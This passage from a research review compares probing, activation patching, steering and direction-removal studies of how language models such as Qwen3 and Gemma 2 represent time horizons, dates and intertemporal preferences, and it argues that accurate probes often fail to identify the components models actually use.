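| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
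| Gemma2-2B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

Probe accuracy correlates only weakly with the measures of use, at 0.04 to 0.31. Encoding the horizon well is therefore weak evidence that a head matters, and choosing heads by probe accuracy would miss most of the important ones.

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so two unrelated lists of ten would share 10 × 10 / 1,152 = 0.09 heads on average. An empty overlap is therefore what we would expect if encoding and use were unrelated, and it isn't evidence that encoding heads are especially unlikely to affect the answer. For stated horizons, the seven pairs of lists share one head in total, compared with 1.1 expected by chance. For implied horizons they share seven, about six times as many as expected by chance. All 14 correlations in the first two columns are also positive, and with hundreds of heads,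 most are too large to be due to chance. Encoding and use are weakly related, perhaps more strongly when the model has to infer the horizon.

Noise in the rankings would make the relation look weaker than it is. The median head has a probe accuracy between 93% and 98%, depending on the model, so many heads have similar accuracies near the top. If the test set had 3,000 sentences, an accuracy of 98% would have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, which could easily change the order of the best heads. Gupta and Shenk reply that the top fifteen heads have more than twelve distinct accuracies, but accuracies over thousands of sentences rarely tie exactly, even when the differences are due to chance.

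The measures of use also agree only weakly with each other. In Qwen3-14B, patching correlates with removal (0.23) only slightly more than with probe accuracy (0.20), so it is hard to argue that patching and removal measure the same thing while patching and probe accuracy measure different things. In Qwen3-4B, probe accuracy correlates more strongly with patching (0.31) than with changes in the head's attention entropy (0.24), even though Gupta and Shenk count both probe accuracy and entropy changes as measures of encoding. The split between encoding and use is clearer in Llama, where probe accuracy correlates at 0.69 with how strongly the head writes along the horizon direction and at 0.24 with patching.

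A more basic problem is that Gupta and Shenk patched one head at a time, which can miss a head's effect when other heads carry the same information. They suspect this redundancy in larger models because the agreement between patching and removal falls steadily as Qwen models grow. One could test it by simultaneously patching the 50 heads with the most accurate probes and comparing the effect with that of patching 50 random heads from the same layers. If the chosen heads had a much larger effect, the model would be using the heads that encode the horizon after all.

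The weak agreement held in six of the seven models at every threshold from 0.001 to 0.15. In the seventh, Pythia, heads with accurate probes largely matched the circuit at thresholds below 0.005. Gupta and Shenk found no small set of specialist heads that both represent the horizon and control the answer, but they leave open whether such heads exist.

### An attention block that several methods flag

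In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found one place that stands out, which sounds like the opposite result. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of one of Gupta and Shenk's models. In the main task, the model chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They searched for the components behind these choices with probes, two versions of attribution patching and exact activation patching. They ran another patching experiment on a task in which the model classified goals as short-term or long-term.

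All four methods other than probing identified the attention block of layer 24, meaning its 32 heads together, as important. Patching on the choice task ranked it first among all components, ahead of the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 and the attention block in layer 21. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. Adding a long-term direction to the residual stream worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it could multiply the odds of a long-term answer by 3.4, and had much less effect from layer 23 on. One possible reason is that only changes made before layer 24 pass through its attention block.

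The methods' agreement on the attention block of layer 24 is more informative than the agreement on layers 17 to 35 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues emphasise. That range covers more than half of a 36-layer model, and patching tends to favour late layers anyway. But the methods are not fully independent, because two of them use the same gradient formula. Both tasks also end in a choice between two options, so the block might copy whichever option the model has picked, whether or not time is involved. Patching it during a choice between two colours, for example, would test this.

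Probes throughout layers 19 to 31 also measured an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy. The direction they used was at right angles to the one for temporal preference. Finding temporal preference in these layers with a probe therefore does not show that the layers are specific to time.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gupta and Shenk patched single heads, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched whole attention blocks, and a block can have a large effect even if each of its 32 heads has a small one. The depths also roughly agree. Layer 24 is at a fractional depth of 0.67, and the components in Gupta and Shenk's circuit for Qwen3-4B average 0.65. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues switched from choices to classification, the leading MLPs were in layers 8 to 11 instead of 31 to 35, so the location also depends on the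 task. That could explain why Gupta and Shenk's probes peaked much earlier, at layers 12 to 14, since they detected the horizon of a sentence, not a preference between two rewards. Patching each head in layer 24 separately, and then all of them together, on Gupta and Shenk's sentences would connect the two sets of results.

The instruction-tuned model's behaviour also shows a gap between encoding and use. Its residual stream arranges time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a deadline of one to five years and offered \$20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, about half the time it chose the option that would arrive too late. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also patched models of other sizes and located the circuit at fractional depths of 0.6 to 0.7. But they concentrated on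 this one model, which is poorly suited to finding the parts that apply the deadline because it ignores the deadline.

### Directions that do steer the answer

A direction that separates short-term from long-term answers can strongly affect what a model chooses. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built one for Qwen3-32B by subtracting the average activation on short-term answers from the average on long-term ones. They added or subtracted it at one layer while the model chose between two new answers. At layer 44 of 64, subtracting the direction lowered the share of long-term choices from 77% to about 34%, and adding it raised the share to 93%. A random direction of the same length never changed the share by more than 5.6 percentage points.

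The same direction also changed choices about money, although money played no part in building it. Without steering, a delayed payment had to be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one, on average, before the model chose it. Steering at layer 40 towards the short term raised this factor to 8.3, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1.

These results show that a readable direction can control behaviour, but they don't show that the behaviour is located in the layer where steering works best, since that layer changed with the task. The direction classified best at layers 24 to 32, while steering had its largest effect on choices between answers at layer 44. When Mráz and Shenk sampled several answers to each money question, steering had its largest effect at layer 32 and its smallest at layer 44.

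Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the direction may represent more than time. Their strongest interventions were also large, at 36–63% of the length of the residual stream vector, and a change that large can alter an answer through a route the model would not normally use. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) likewise cautions that, in its own experiments on time-series forecasting models, changing a hidden state along a direction does not establish that the model naturally uses that direction.

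### Removing what a probe reads

Removing information the model already has tests more directly whether the model normally uses it. *When and How Long?* applies this test to questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd (99). A date's position in the year is circular, since December 31st is next to January 1st, so the probe predicts the sine and cosine of that position. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.981.

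The study then removed the directions that the probe uses. If the rows of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the removal is

$$x \mapsto x - U^\top U x$$

This lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 42%. Removing four directions from the same layer, chosen by a search for those whose removal does the most damage, lowered accuracy to zero. The table compares several removals.

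| Removed from layer 1 | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.04 |
| The probe's directions | 0.6 |
| 50 interpretable features linked to the date | 11.5 |
| The four directions along which activations vary most | 18.5 |
| The four directions from the search | 42 |

The probe's directions are about 88° from the four damaging directions found by the search. Two random sets of $k$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are about $\arccos\sqrt{k/d}$ apart, which is 88.3° for two directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. The probe's directions are therefore no closer to the damaging ones than random directions would be, so the large angle is not evidence that the two sets are opposed.

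The study found the same contrast in three more models with up to 9 billion parameters, and in Gemma on single-digit addition and on distances along a number line. This is strong evidence that an accurate probe can read directions whose removal makes little difference. The model may still use the date information, however. The supplement seems to describe a removal at the position just before the answer. If so, later heads could still read both dates from their original positions, and removing the dates from layer 1 at that one position would probably have little effect.

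The evidence that the four damaging directions compute the duration is weaker. Distributed alignment search, the method used to find them, normally looks for a part of the activations that changes the answer when researchers swap it between two inputs, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) explains. Here researchers optimized the search for damage, so it was bound to find directions whose removal causes a large loss if any existed. Random directions are an easy comparison for such a search, and a harder one is the four directions with the most variation. The study found those four without using the right answers, yet removing them already caused a loss of 18.5 points.

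After the removal, the model no longer began its answers with a number. A model that had lost only the duration should still give some number of days. The loss on the right answer also rose by 69 nats. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of only about 12.5, so the removal must have pushed the model towards other tokens.

Removing the same directions did not affect simple sums or counting, though it did lower accuracy from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about taking objects away. The directions may be tied to the wording of the duration questions. Asking how many days are in a week would help check this, because the answer is a number of days but requires no calculation with dates.

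At the level of heads, the duration study found the same disagreement as Gupta and Shenk. It ranked Gemma's 208 heads by how clearly their attention scores favour dates a fixed distance apart, usually 30 or 61 days, and again by attribution patching. The rank correlation was 0.035. Still, 12 of the 24 heads with the clearest attention pattern were among the top 48 by attribution patching, compared with about 5.5 expected by chance.

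Removing any one of the heads with this pattern had no effect, but removing the top ten together lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Gupta and Shenk's single-head tests could have missed a joint effect like this. The attention pattern alone is also unreliable, because 133 heads met the criterion in the untrained Pythia 1.4B and only 62 did after training.

### When the decoded information matters

In other studies, interfering with what a probe or similar method decodes does change the answer. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found a small subspace that encodes numbers such as a person's year of birth. Changing the activations within it altered models' answers to questions about who was born first. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) studied how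 models arrange concepts in their activations. Another version of that work, *shape happens*, reports that adding noise to the subspaces that encode dates and other expressions of time lowers accuracy significantly, while noise in random subspaces has hardly any effect.

Each task therefore needs its own test of whether decoded information matters. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) runs a careful one, searching for a single direction that, when swapped between prompts with different years, changes the tense of the model's next word. It compares this direction with a random one, repeats the whole search on a model with random weights, and tries swapping in four-digit numbers from maths problems. The duration study's damaging directions most need the random-weights control, which shows how much a search can achieve when the model has learned nothing. The maths-number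 control would also suit horizon classification, because a direction that responds to "five years" as a length of time should respond much less to the five in "five apples".
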